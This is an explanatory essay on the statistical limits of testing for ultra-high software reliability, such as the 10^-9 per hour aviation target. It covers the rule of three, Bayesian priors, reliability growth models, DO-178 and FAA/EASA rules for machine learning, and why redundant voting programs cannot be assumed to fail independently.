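# The limits of testing as proof of ultra-high reliability and of independent failure

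## What failure rates, statistical tests and redundancy mean

Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail and how to find out. The most direct evidence comes from testing, in which engineers run a system under realistic conditions, count the failures, and estimate how often it will fail in service. This works for most products and many safety devices. It stops working when the requirement is very strict, as with airliner flight controls, which must fail less than once in a billion hours. A test can show that failures are rare only if it runs long enough that more frequent failures would probably have appeared.

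Designers often respond by fitting several systems that do the same job, as backups for one another. If each fails rarely, all of them should fail together even less often. How much less often depends on whether their failures are related, which is as hard to show by testing as the rarity of a single system's failures. This problem has long affected aircraft and nuclear reactors, and it now also affects self-driving cars and groups of AI language models that check one another's answers.

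### Why a program that never varies can fail at random

Software does not wear out as mechanical parts do. A fault is in a program from the day somebody writes it, and the program always gives the same output when it starts from the same state and receives the same input. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), accept that a program is therefore either correct or incorrect, but explain that it can still have a failure rate. Its inputs come from its surroundings, and nobody can predict when the next input that triggers a fault will arrive. Failures therefore occur at random even though the fault itself is deterministic.

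Ladkin and Littlewood formalise this in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015). They mark each possible input 1 if the program handles it correctly and 0 if it does not. The marks never change, but the next input varies, and each input has some probability of being next. The probability that the program fails on its next input, p, is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs marked 0. If a program mishandles just two inputs, one with a probability of one in 10,000 and the other one in a million, p is 0.000101, and nearly all of that comes from the first input.

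A system's operational profile is the distribution of inputs it meets in real use. A single input can contain many values. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, describes a control program that reads two variables in each of 100 cycles, so its input is the whole sequence of 200 values. Memory contents left over from other programs can also be part of the input if they affect what the program does. Since p depends on the profile, the same code can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Faults also differ greatly in how often they cause failures. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

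Engineers express reliability in one of two ways. For a system that works continuously, such as a flight-control computer, they use a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour (or per mile, or per input). For a system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, they use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. Both measures apply to a household fuse, which carries current all day and must break the circuit when the current is too high.

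If a program fails on each input with probability p, its chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If it takes K inputs an hour, its chance of failing at least once in t hours is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt). A program that reads one input a second and fails on one in a million has about a 0.36 percent chance of failing in any given hour. That is far short of what Butler and Finelli call ultra-high reliability, a failure rate below 10^-7 per hour.

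### What a run of passed tests shows

Suppose that testers draw n inputs at random from the operational profile and the program handles all of them correctly. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p and the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. To find the value at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty, set

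(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A system with a failure probability above 3/n has less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. The testers can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

At 95 percent confidence, a thousand tests without a failure support a claim that the program fails on fewer than about one input in 333, and a million support a claim of fewer than about one in 333,000. A claim of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free tests, or about 4,600 at 99 percent confidence. For continuous operation, the calculation uses hours without failure instead of tests. In both cases, claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing.

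The bound reflects only what the testers have learned, and the program may be much more reliable than that or even have no faults. But a program that fails on one input in 1,000 still has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests, so testers cannot distinguish it from a faultless program by a clean run of that length. Littlewood therefore distinguishes achieving a level of reliability from demonstrating it before the system enters service. Some systems have proved extraordinarily reliable over decades of use, but that evidence was not available on their first day.

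The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is over many uses, not the probability that this particular system meets the bound. To get that probability, an assessor needs a prior, a statement of what he or she believed about the failure rate before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked through the case of an assessor who starts out knowing nothing. After t₀ hours without a failure, this assessor should put the chance of surviving a further t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure give even odds of surviving another thousand, and only one chance in ten of surviving another nine thousand. An assessor who began with more confidence would end with more, but the extra confidence would come from the prior, not the test.

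### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation holds under four conditions, all harder to meet than they look: the test inputs represent those in real use, the tests are independent of one another, the system stays the same throughout, and the testers can reliably tell a right output from a wrong one.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test profile must be identical to the profile in use. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The maker's operating records will probably contain no instance of that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two profiles differ only at that point. In their other example, a developer had deliberately avoided any use of GPS and assured the assessors that the software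 did not depend on it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that such problems discredit the whole approach. They describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. They add that running a million copies for an hour each gives little evidence about whether one copy will run for two hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that a test of date-dependent software has to sample the dates on which people will use it, and that leaving some out is a textbook mistake. That seems right, but the GPS case is harder for them to answer, because the developer had looked for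 the dependence and believed it absent. Testers need to know what belongs in a profile to sample it properly, and they cannot get that knowledge from a formula.

Independence between tests fails when one run affects the next or when conditions persist from run to run. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a counter that works 65,535 times, then wraps round to zero and produces a wrong output. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the tester should reset the program to a known state before each trial, as developers of shutdown devices do, because trials without a reset do not fit the Bernoulli model. The assumption of independence is believable for a reactor shutdown system, whose demands may come a year apart, but much less so for a car. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out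 that a sudden change in driving conditions can make an autonomous vehicle commit several mistakes in a row. Ignoring such correlation can make the bound on the failure probability far too low. If 1,000 tests fall into 50 groups of 20, and all the tests in a group pass or fail together, the testers have only 50 independent results, and their bound is about 6 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

The third condition, a fixed system, means that the count of tests restarts after each repair. Running for 10,000 hours without failure is different evidence from running for 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten faults removed, even though neither program has a known fault at the end. The last repair may have introduced a new fault, and there is in principle no limit to how bad it could be. Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests since the repair.

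Finally, someone or something has to judge each output. Testers call this judge an oracle, and Strigini and Littlewood note that oracles are usually imperfect in practice. If an oracle catches each failure with probability c, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − cp)^n, and the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(cn). Missing half of all failures therefore doubles the bound. If the oracle cannot detect a whole class of failures, the tests give no bound for that class. Medicine has the same difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarize clinical trials, gives the 3/n rule for trials that report no side effects, but advises readers to check first how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

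Statistical testing is still useful despite these conditions, as Littlewood and Strigini argue persuasively in their reply. When the target is modest, such as one failure in 1,000 demands, and the demands are well understood, engineers can meet the conditions and run the tests. Both sides of the dispute agree that testing cannot show that a system meets the strictest targets.

### Redundancy, voting and independence

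Redundancy means using two or more systems, called channels, where one would do the job. With three channels, a designer can add a voter, a device that compares the outputs and passes on the one that most channels agree on, so that two correct channels outvote a faulty one. With two channels, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one. Two channels can still be enough for a reactor shutdown system, which can shut the reactor down whenever either channel signals a shutdown. It then fails to protect only if both channels miss the same demand.

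Joint failure, in which two or more channels fail on the same input or demand, defeats these arrangements. Two channels fail independently if the probability of joint failure equals the product of their individual failure probabilities. Learning that one channel has failed on an input then doesn't change the probability that the other has failed on it.

If two channels each fail on one input in 1,000, each will fail about 1,000 times over a million inputs. If they fail independently, both will fail on about one of those million inputs, so their joint failure probability is one in a million. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, the joint failure probability is one in 1,000, and the second channel adds nothing. Intermediate cases are also possible. If a tenth of the inputs that make one channel fail also make the other fail, they fail together once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times as often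 as they would if they failed independently. Each channel's own test record looks the same in all of these cases.

Assuming that two channels fail independently greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Under the 3/n bound, showing directly that the pair fails together on fewer than one input in a million takes about three million tests without a joint failure. Showing that each channel fails on fewer than one input in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free tests per channel, and if the failures are independent, multiplying the two rates gives the same one-in-a-million figure. That figure then depends on the assumption of independence instead of on millions of tests of the pair.

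It is sometimes reasonable to assume that hardware components break or wear out independently. Butler and Finelli accept this assumption for components in separate housings with their own power supplies, electrical isolation and good shielding. Even then, heat, a flood or an explosion can disable them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that components fail together because of something they share. That may be a location, parts from the same supplier, a specification or, for AI models, training data. Two copies of a program contain the same faults, so running a second copy gives no protection against them.

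The natural remedy is to have separate teams write separate versions. Butler and Finelli warn in a footnote that "independent programming", in which the teams don't talk to each other or share code, is not the same as independent manifestation of errors, which concerns how the finished programs behave. Teams that never met can misread the same ambiguous sentence in a specification. Littlewood adds that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so a failure by one version is a sign that the input is hard, which raises the chance that the other version has failed on it too. Versions can therefore fail together even if nobody copied anything and no two programmers made the same mistake. Separate versions still tend to be more reliable than a single one, but measuring how much more from a particular pair's behavior requires the testing that redundancy was meant to avoid.

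People who build aircraft, reactors, self-driving cars and groups of AI models still have to decide whether a system is safe enough to use, often with far fewer tests than the bound requires. They may point to careful development, mathematical proof, experience with similar systems or the diversity of the channels. What supports the claim that a system is safe enough when there are too few tests to show it?

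## Flight-control software that may fail once in a billion hours

In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers read the pilot's controls and the aircraft's sensors, typically ten or more times a second, and work out how far each control surface on the wings and tail should move. A serious error during landing could kill everyone on board, so aviation authorities usually want such failures to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

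### Where the figure comes from

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from Concorde. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide for aircraft makers, British regulators in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these, and concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically. They gave each an equal share of the total, a hundredth of 10^-7, or 10^-9 per flight hour. The FAA adopted this scheme in 1982 and still uses the same values.

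The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Such a condition should be so unlikely that it is not expected to occur during the whole operating life of all airplanes of a given type, with an average probability on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. Less severe failures may be more frequent, up to about 10^-7 per hour for one that could kill a few passengers and 10^-5 for one that significantly reduces safety margins.

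Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a system fails catastrophically at a rate of 10^-9 per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure. Their figure implies about 100 million flight hours, or nine hours a day for each aircraft. They thought 10^-9 was a reasonable requirement for each system because an airliner has many critical systems. If all hundred failure conditions in the British scheme were exactly at the limit, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average in those 30 years.

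The requirement is sensible for a fleet, but testing cannot come close to demonstrating that software meets it. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour with 95 percent confidence requires three billion hours without a failure, thirty times what the whole fleet flies in its life. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety electronics, gives the same figure for its highest safety level, in a table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce.

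### Running copies until one fails

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, looked for ways to shorten the test. They took a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a 10-hour flight, and started with life testing. In a life test, engineers run n copies of a system, replace any that fail, and stop after r failures. If the average time to failure is μ, the test should last

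D = μ × r/n.

A system that just meets the requirement has an average time to failure of 10/(−ln(1 − 10^-9)), or about 10^10 hours. A test of a single copy should therefore take about 1.14 million years to produce the first failure. Testing ten copies cuts the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies cuts it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

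A test that stops at the first failure is also unreliable. Suppose testers want to distinguish a good system, with an average time to failure of 10^10 hours, from a bad one that fails ten times as often. If they set the pass mark so that a good system fails the test only 5 percent of the time, and stop after one failure, the bad system will pass more than half the time. To cut that chance to a percent or two, they have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years even when testing 10,000 copies at once.

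### Learning from the bugs already found

Testers normally repair a program when it fails, and the failures then become less frequent. A reliability growth model is a formula that engineers fit to this trend to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. If the prediction is trustworthy, they don't have to start counting test hours from zero each time they change the program.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier NASA experiment, in which Nagel and Skrivan had removed bugs one by one from six programs. One of these, program A1, failed on 98 percent of inputs when one bug had gone and on about one input in 1,300 when six had gone. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the failure probabilities gives

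ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415k,

where k is the number of bugs removed, so each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of what it was.

A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second receives 360,000 inputs in a 10-hour flight. To keep its probability of failure over the flight to 10^-9, it must fail on no more than 2.78 × 10^-15 of its inputs. The fitted line falls below that value once testers have removed 23 bugs. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10^14 inputs, so at ten inputs a second the testers should expect to wait 3.4 × 10^5 years for that bug alone.

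The other programs improved at very different speeds. B2 needed only nine bugs removed and A3 needed 58, yet the wait for the last bug was 45,000 years for B2 and 680,000 for A3. The waits are long mainly because the last bug that must be removed causes failures at a rate not far above the target, and bugs that rarely cause failures take longer to find. The particular formula has little to do with it. Waiting for that last bug is therefore nearly as bad as testing the finished program. The calculation also favors growth models, because it assumes that a line fitted to six points still holds at failure probabilities more than eleven orders of magnitude below the last point.

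Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern of diminishing returns in records from a real command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total time on test rose from 6,380 to 74,364. The estimate improved less than fourfold for almost twelve times as much testing. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems reliability eventually stops improving, because each repair is as likely to reduce it as to improve it.

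### When faster testing works

A computer can sometimes run through inputs much faster than they arrive in real use. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time as

D = R × K × t/P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in service, t is the length of the mission and P is the failure probability allowed for it. A system that receives few inputs has few chances to fail, so it can have a higher failure probability on each. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the time to the first expected failure for the 10-hour requirement is as follows.

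| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| Ten a second | 1.14 million years |
| One a second | 114,000 years |
| One a minute | 1,900 years |
| One an hour | 31.7 years |
| One a day | 1.3 years |
| One a month | 16 days |

Engineers can therefore test even an ultra-high reliability requirement for a program that receives one input a day or less. This doesn't help with flight controls, whose input rate depends on the physics of flying. The lower rows are also optimistic, since slow systems usually do more computing on each input, and a person or program has to check every answer. Faster testing helps growth models less than one might hope. With one input a minute and testing at 1,000 times normal speed, finding the last necessary bug in the six NASA programs would still take between 19 and 66 years.

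In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) replies that many useful programs are small enough to escape these limits. His group at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory built an automatic tester for a control algorithm already in service, and it ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. A program that reads three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs. At the tester's speed, a 32-core machine could try them all in under four hours, so no statistics would be needed.

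However, the method quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. One more 8-bit integer would multiply the number of possible inputs by 256 and raise the testing time to about 39 days, and a second would raise it to 27 years. Memory of earlier inputs, which flight-control programs depend on, has the same effect. When a complete test is impossible, Ashmore uses sampling. Showing with 99 percent confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in a million takes 4.61 million tests, which his machine could run in about eight minutes. For a program that runs continuously, showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once per million hours takes 4.61 million hours. Ashmore concedes that this is barely plausible, and one failure per million hours is still a thousand times the rate that the aviation requirement allows.

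His timings also support the point about checking answers, since deciding whether they were right took nearly all of the time. Without the checks, the program could run about a million cases a second on each core.

### How much an assessor must believe beforehand

So far the test has been the only evidence. An assessor who already has reasons to trust the software might hope to need much less of it, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong those reasons would have to be. They describe the assessor's belief about the failure rate λ by a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The numbers a and b act roughly like a record of a failures in b hours. If the assessor then watches x failures in t₀ hours, the new belief is also a gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + t₀ in place of b. The expected failure rate moves from a/b to (a + x)/(b +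 t₀). If there were no failures, the chance of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

Ignorance is hard to express in this form. The seemingly natural choice of making a and b almost zero doesn't work when the test has produced no failures, because the resulting probabilities don't add up to one and are useless for prediction. Littlewood and Strigini instead gave every value of λ equal weight before the test. After t₀ hours without a failure, the density for λ becomes t₀e^(−λt₀). A system with failure rate λ survives t more hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over the density gives the earlier formula, t₀/(t₀ + t).

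Suppose an assessor with no prior knowledge of the software's reliability sees it run for t₀ hours without failure. The assessor should then put the chance of a failure in the next hour at about 1/t₀, which is about one in a thousand after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours. Reaching 10^-9 takes a billion failure-free hours, and even then the assessor should give the software only a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure.

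Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since real assessors know something about how the developers work. They therefore worked out what an assessor must have believed before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours. Several combinations of a and b lead to that conclusion. With a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, the assessor starts out giving the system a 45.8 percent chance of lasting a million hours. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the starting figure is 49.9 percent. The test raises the assessor's estimate by a few percentage points at most, so the assessor must have more or less believed in a million-hour system already. A million hours is a modest target by the standards of flight control.

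The conclusion doesn't depend on accepting Bayesian statistics. Littlewood and Strigini note that Bayesian and classical methods usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is very strong. The dispute is about what could justify a prior that strong.

### What could justify the belief

Mechanical engineers often have good grounds for confidence in a part before they test it, because they can make it stronger than its expected load requires. A beam that holds ten tons will also hold five. Software lacks this continuity. A program can process a large number correctly and fail on a smaller one, and its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from excess stress, which a designer could allow for. Engineers can keep a design simple or change a proven one in small steps. Both help, but an assessor can't determine from either how much confidence to place in the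 software.

Another common argument is that the developer's methods have worked before. Suppose that each project has the same unknown chance of success, meaning that its product reaches the required reliability. An assessor who starts with no idea of that chance and then sees n successes in n projects should put the probability of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the new product falls short. Reducing that to one in a hundred would take 98 successes and no failures.

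Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether, and how much, experience of building an automatic landing system should count toward a fly-by-wire system. Nobody has a measure of similarity that would answer the question. The formula also requires knowing that the earlier projects succeeded, and confirming a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour would take decades of service.

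Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, compares the required belief with the fault rates the best developers achieve. The lowest rates he knew of came from the British company Praxis, which measured 0.22 faults per thousand lines of code in a system that advises helicopters landing on ships and 0.04 per thousand in a smart-card project, or roughly four faults in about 100,000 lines. He asks how anyone who knows these figures could be confident, before testing, that a program will fail less than once in a million hours.

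His argument needs one more step, because a fault may cause failures so seldom that it hardly matters. One of the rare faults in the IBM data, which causes a failure once in 5,000 years, has a failure rate of about 2.3 × 10^-8 per hour. That by itself is more than twenty times the aviation limit. To meet the limit, a program must have no faults, or only faults that cause failures extraordinarily rarely. Mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of fault and so may support a stronger prior, but it relies on a description of the system and its surroundings that may be wrong.

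### Approving software without a number

Aviation leaves software errors out of the probability calculation. Under DO-178, the industry's standard for airborne software, developers show how they wrote, reviewed and tested a program, with more demanding work for programs whose failure would be more dangerous. The standard sets no failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote a 1992 draft whose drafters had looked for a way to estimate the probability of remaining errors and found none that deserved enough confidence. The current edition, DO-178C (2011), keeps this position. According to the passage Daniels and Tudor quote from it, developing software to a given level does not make it possible to assign the software a failure rate.

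Littlewood and Strigini objected that aviation was demanding a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could show it, accepting different and insufficient evidence. They argued that if the 10^-9 figure comes from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it has to cover failures from design errors too. A crash is just as harmful to passengers whether a worn part or a wrong line of code causes it.

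Ashmore's more practical objection is that a missing number can mislead engineers about what to improve. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and the mechanical part fails with probability 10^-2. Another component, with a failure probability of 10^-5, can bring down the system by itself. Analysts who have no figure for the program sometimes use a nominal value such as 10^-31. The single component then appears to account for nearly all the risk, so the engineers work on that. But if they could justify only 10^-2 for the program, it and the mechanical part would fail together with probability 10^-4, assuming independence. The pair would then contribute ten times as much risk as the single component, and the engineers would have worked on the wrong part of the system.

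Defenders of DO-178 can point to its record. Daniels and Tudor report that no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed under the standard's 1992 edition or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. They put the world fleet at about 27,000 commercial jets. If roughly half that number flew nine hours a day for 29 years, which is a guess, they accumulated about 1.3 billion hours. The rule of three would then put the rate of such losses below about 2.3 × 10^-9 per hour for all the software on an aircraft combined. This record is impressive, although some of those jets carried older software and the true total of hours is uncertain.

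The record is weaker evidence than it appears, for two reasons. It averages over many programs that thousands of engineers refined over decades, while an authority has to approve one new program before it has flown with passengers. It also leaves out cases in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge this and list several such cases. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway after its software delayed the braking devices until both main wheel struts registered weight. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software responded to a failed sensor by forcing the nose down, as specified. Daniels and Tudor sensibly conclude that the industry should concentrate on getting requirements right. But testers who check a program against the same mistaken requirements won't find such errors, however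 long they test.

Other engineers would drop the numerical claims. Ladkin considers three kinds of company: those that set a target failure rate and then argue that they have met it, those that rely on a certified development process, and those that use mathematical methods and measure the results. He thinks most highly of the last group, whose methods demonstrably eliminate whole classes of error. But he thinks none of the three can support claims of ultra-low failure rates, and his advice on such claims is "Best simply to give them up."

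### Faster simulation and the doubts that remain

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), some twenty years after their first paper. By then, some engineers they respected had rejected probabilities for design faults as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-deception. Other critics used Littlewood and Strigini's own arguments to defend the existing rules, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate 10^-9, DO-178 is right not to require it.

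They replied that the two groups disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, which is a question about probabilities whether or not anyone writes down a number. If the calculation shows only limited grounds for confidence in a new flight-control system, they regard that as useful information. The authorities could then hold the system back, or openly accept a less strict requirement for its early years, as a political decision about risk. They also complained that the industry had wasted twenty years when it could have collected evidence on how well its methods work. For example, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

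Many people had credited them with setting a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10^-4 or 10^-5, below which no claim about software could be credible. They denied having said this and called the idea absurd. The claims an assessor can make depend on the system, the evidence and what is known about similar systems. A claim that is credible for a device with a few lines of code may not be credible for a national air traffic control network.

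They also acknowledged that advances in computing had made much more testing possible. Butler and Finelli had assumed a few expensive physical copies of the flight computer, but engineers can now run flight software on emulators, programs that imitate that computer. If a company used 10,000 emulators, each running 100 times as fast as the real computer, it could test a million hours of flight every hour and reach three billion in about four months. This would make a test that looked impossible in 1993 feasible, though expensive.

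The claim then depends on whether the simulated flights and the automatic checks are right. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the simulation leaves out something important, and that in this case the true failure rate could be 10^-5 per hour. That possibility alone adds 10^-7 to the expected failure rate, a hundred times the limit, and more simulated hours would not reduce it. To justify the claim, the assessor would need more confidence in the simulator than people usually have in complicated software. Faster simulation has removed the shortage of test hours that was the main concern of the 1993 papers, but it has not made it possible to demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour.

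### Current rules and machine learning

The FAA keeps the 10^-9 figure in its present guidance but treats it with some caution. The guidance accompanies a revised rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), issued that August. The FAA says exhaustive testing may still find design errors in simple systems. For complex systems, such testing may be impossible, because nobody can list all the possible states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Aircraft makers may then rely on development assurance, meaning disciplined checks on requirements, design and code, for which the FAA accepts DO-178. The agency uses its probability values only for hazards that can be controlled statistically, and does not consider a calculated 10^-9 sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also generally does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however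 improbable the failure is calculated to be.

Machine learning makes this approach harder to apply. Development assurance depends on tracing each part of a program back to a written requirement, but a learned model gets its behavior from training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges, in a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, that engineers may be unable to describe such a system's behavior fully by breaking requirements down in the usual way. The agency insists that AI must not lower safety expectations. The evidence it wants includes proof that the data represent the conditions of use, tests of whether the model handles new and disturbed inputs, and monitoring in service for declining performance or changes in the data. The paper sets no failure rate for a learned model.

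EASA is still writing the detailed rules. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety and intends to extend them eventually to areas of aviation that the Act doesn't name. In June, EASA (2026) released a further draft of its technical guidance for comment. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations in which the responsible person is remote or absent.

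Statistical testing works the same way for a learned model as for any other program, and has the same limits. A controller that takes ten inputs a second receives 36,000 an hour, so even after a million test inputs without an error, it could still make an error about every nine hours. Not every error would endanger the aircraft, but this rate is far above 10^-9 per hour. For ordinary software, engineers also rely on the development record to fill the gap, but that record is weaker for a learned model.

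For flight controls, EASA has wanted more than development assurance, even with conventional software. At a meeting described by Daniels and Tudor, its representative said the agency would not accept careful development as the only protection against an error that disables all the flight controls at once. EASA does not insist on separately written programs, but has promoted them as a safeguard. The FAA disagreed, and in 2022 the two agencies were still trying to agree. Daniels and Tudor note that the European position rested on a draft that EASA had never formally issued. Separately written programs are appealing because, if they seldom made the same error, none of them would have to reach 10^-9 alone.

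## Three voting programs and the assumption that they fail independently

Suppose three teams each write a flight-control program from the same specification, and a voter passes on the majority output for every input. In the second half of their paper, Butler and Finelli ask whether this arrangement lets engineers demonstrate ultra-high reliability with a practical amount of testing. They adapted the central step of their argument from Douglas Miller's report for NASA, *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (1988).

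### What independence would save

The system fails on an input when two or more programs fail on it. This definition is a little harsh, since two programs may give different wrong answers, and the voter would then notice that it has no majority. It is also a little generous, since it assumes a voter that never fails. If each program fails on an input with probability p and they fail independently, each of the three pairs fails together with probability p², and the system fails with probability

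3p² − 2p³.

The second term corrects for inputs on which all three programs fail, because adding the probabilities for the three pairs counts those inputs three times. The correction is negligible when p is small.

Butler and Finelli take p = 10^-6 and one input a second, or 3,600 an hour. One program alone would fail about every 11.6 days. Three programs with a voter would fail at a rate of

3p² × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10^-8 per hour,

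which is about once in 10,600 years. This counts as ultra-high reliability by their definition, though it is still ten times the aviation limit.

Testing one program takes far less time than testing the whole system. By the rule of three, showing that one program fails on fewer than one input in a million takes three million failure-free inputs, or five weeks at one a second. Showing directly that the whole system fails less than 1.08 × 10^-8 times an hour would take about 32,000 years. Engineers still use this shortcut. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on assisted and automated driving, describes giving each redundant channel its own validation target to reduce the work, and warns that the channels must not share failure modes.

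### The best and worst cases

If the three programs don't fail independently, the system could be much more or much less reliable than if they did. It never fails if no two programs ever fail on the same input. For the worst case, Butler and Finelli use a failure probability of 3p per input, roughly the chance that at least one program fails. The probability of failure over an hour could then be anywhere from 0 to about 10^-2.

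The true upper limit is half of that, because one program failing alone cannot make the system fail. Over a billion inputs, each program fails about 1,000 times, for a total of 3,000 program failures. Each system failure requires at least two of these, so there can be at most 1,500. The limit is therefore 3p/2 per input, or 5.4 × 10^-3 per hour. The system reaches this limit if each pair of programs fails together 500 times and all three never fail together.

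Since 3p/2 is more than p, three voting programs can fail half again as often as one program on its own. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, proves the general result for an odd number m of voters whose average error rate p is below one half. The majority can be wrong with probability up to

2p(1 − 1/(m + 1)).

Three classifiers that are each wrong 10 percent of the time can produce a majority vote that is wrong 15 percent of the time, and with more voters the worst case approaches twice the error rate of a single classifier. A pair of reactor shutdown channels does not have this risk, because either channel can shut the reactor down alone, so the pair is never worse than its better channel.

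For the three programs, the upper limit is 500,000 times the figure obtained by assuming independence. Testing each program separately cannot narrow this range, even if the testers learn each program's failure probability exactly.

### Splitting the failure probability in two

Miller's decomposition separates what those tests can reveal from what they can't. Let p1, p2 and p3 be the programs' own failure probabilities, q12 the probability that programs 1 and 2 fail on the same input, and q123 the probability that all three do. The system's failure probability is then exactly

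q12 + q13 + q23 − 2q123.

Each joint probability equals the product that independence would give plus a remainder. For programs 1 and 2 the remainder is c12 = q12 − p1p2, which statisticians call a covariance. Replacing every joint probability in this way gives

(p1p2 + p1p3 + p2p3 − 2p1p2p3) + (c12 + c13 + c23 − 2c123).

Testers can calculate the first bracket from separate tests of each program, and in the example it is 3 × 10^-12. The second bracket is zero if the programs fail independently, but otherwise it can be as large as 1.5 × 10^-6. Only tests that run the programs on the same inputs provide any information about the second bracket.

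Those tests must be extremely long. Whenever programs 1 and 2 fail together the system fails, so q12 can't exceed the system's failure probability, and the same holds for the other pairs. A system that takes 3,600 inputs an hour and must fail less than once in a billion hours can fail on no more than 2.8 × 10^-13 of its inputs, so each pair can fail together on no more than that fraction. Showing this by the rule of three takes about 1.1 × 10^13 inputs without a joint failure, or three billion hours of testing. Testing a single program against the aviation limit takes just as long, and Miller concludes that "we are back to the original problem".

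The term for all three programs does not solve this problem. If every pair fails independently, the system's failure probability must lie between p² and 3p², whatever happens to all three together. Dependence among the three can then only lower the system's failure probability, and by a factor of three at most, so nearly all the danger comes from dependence between pairs.

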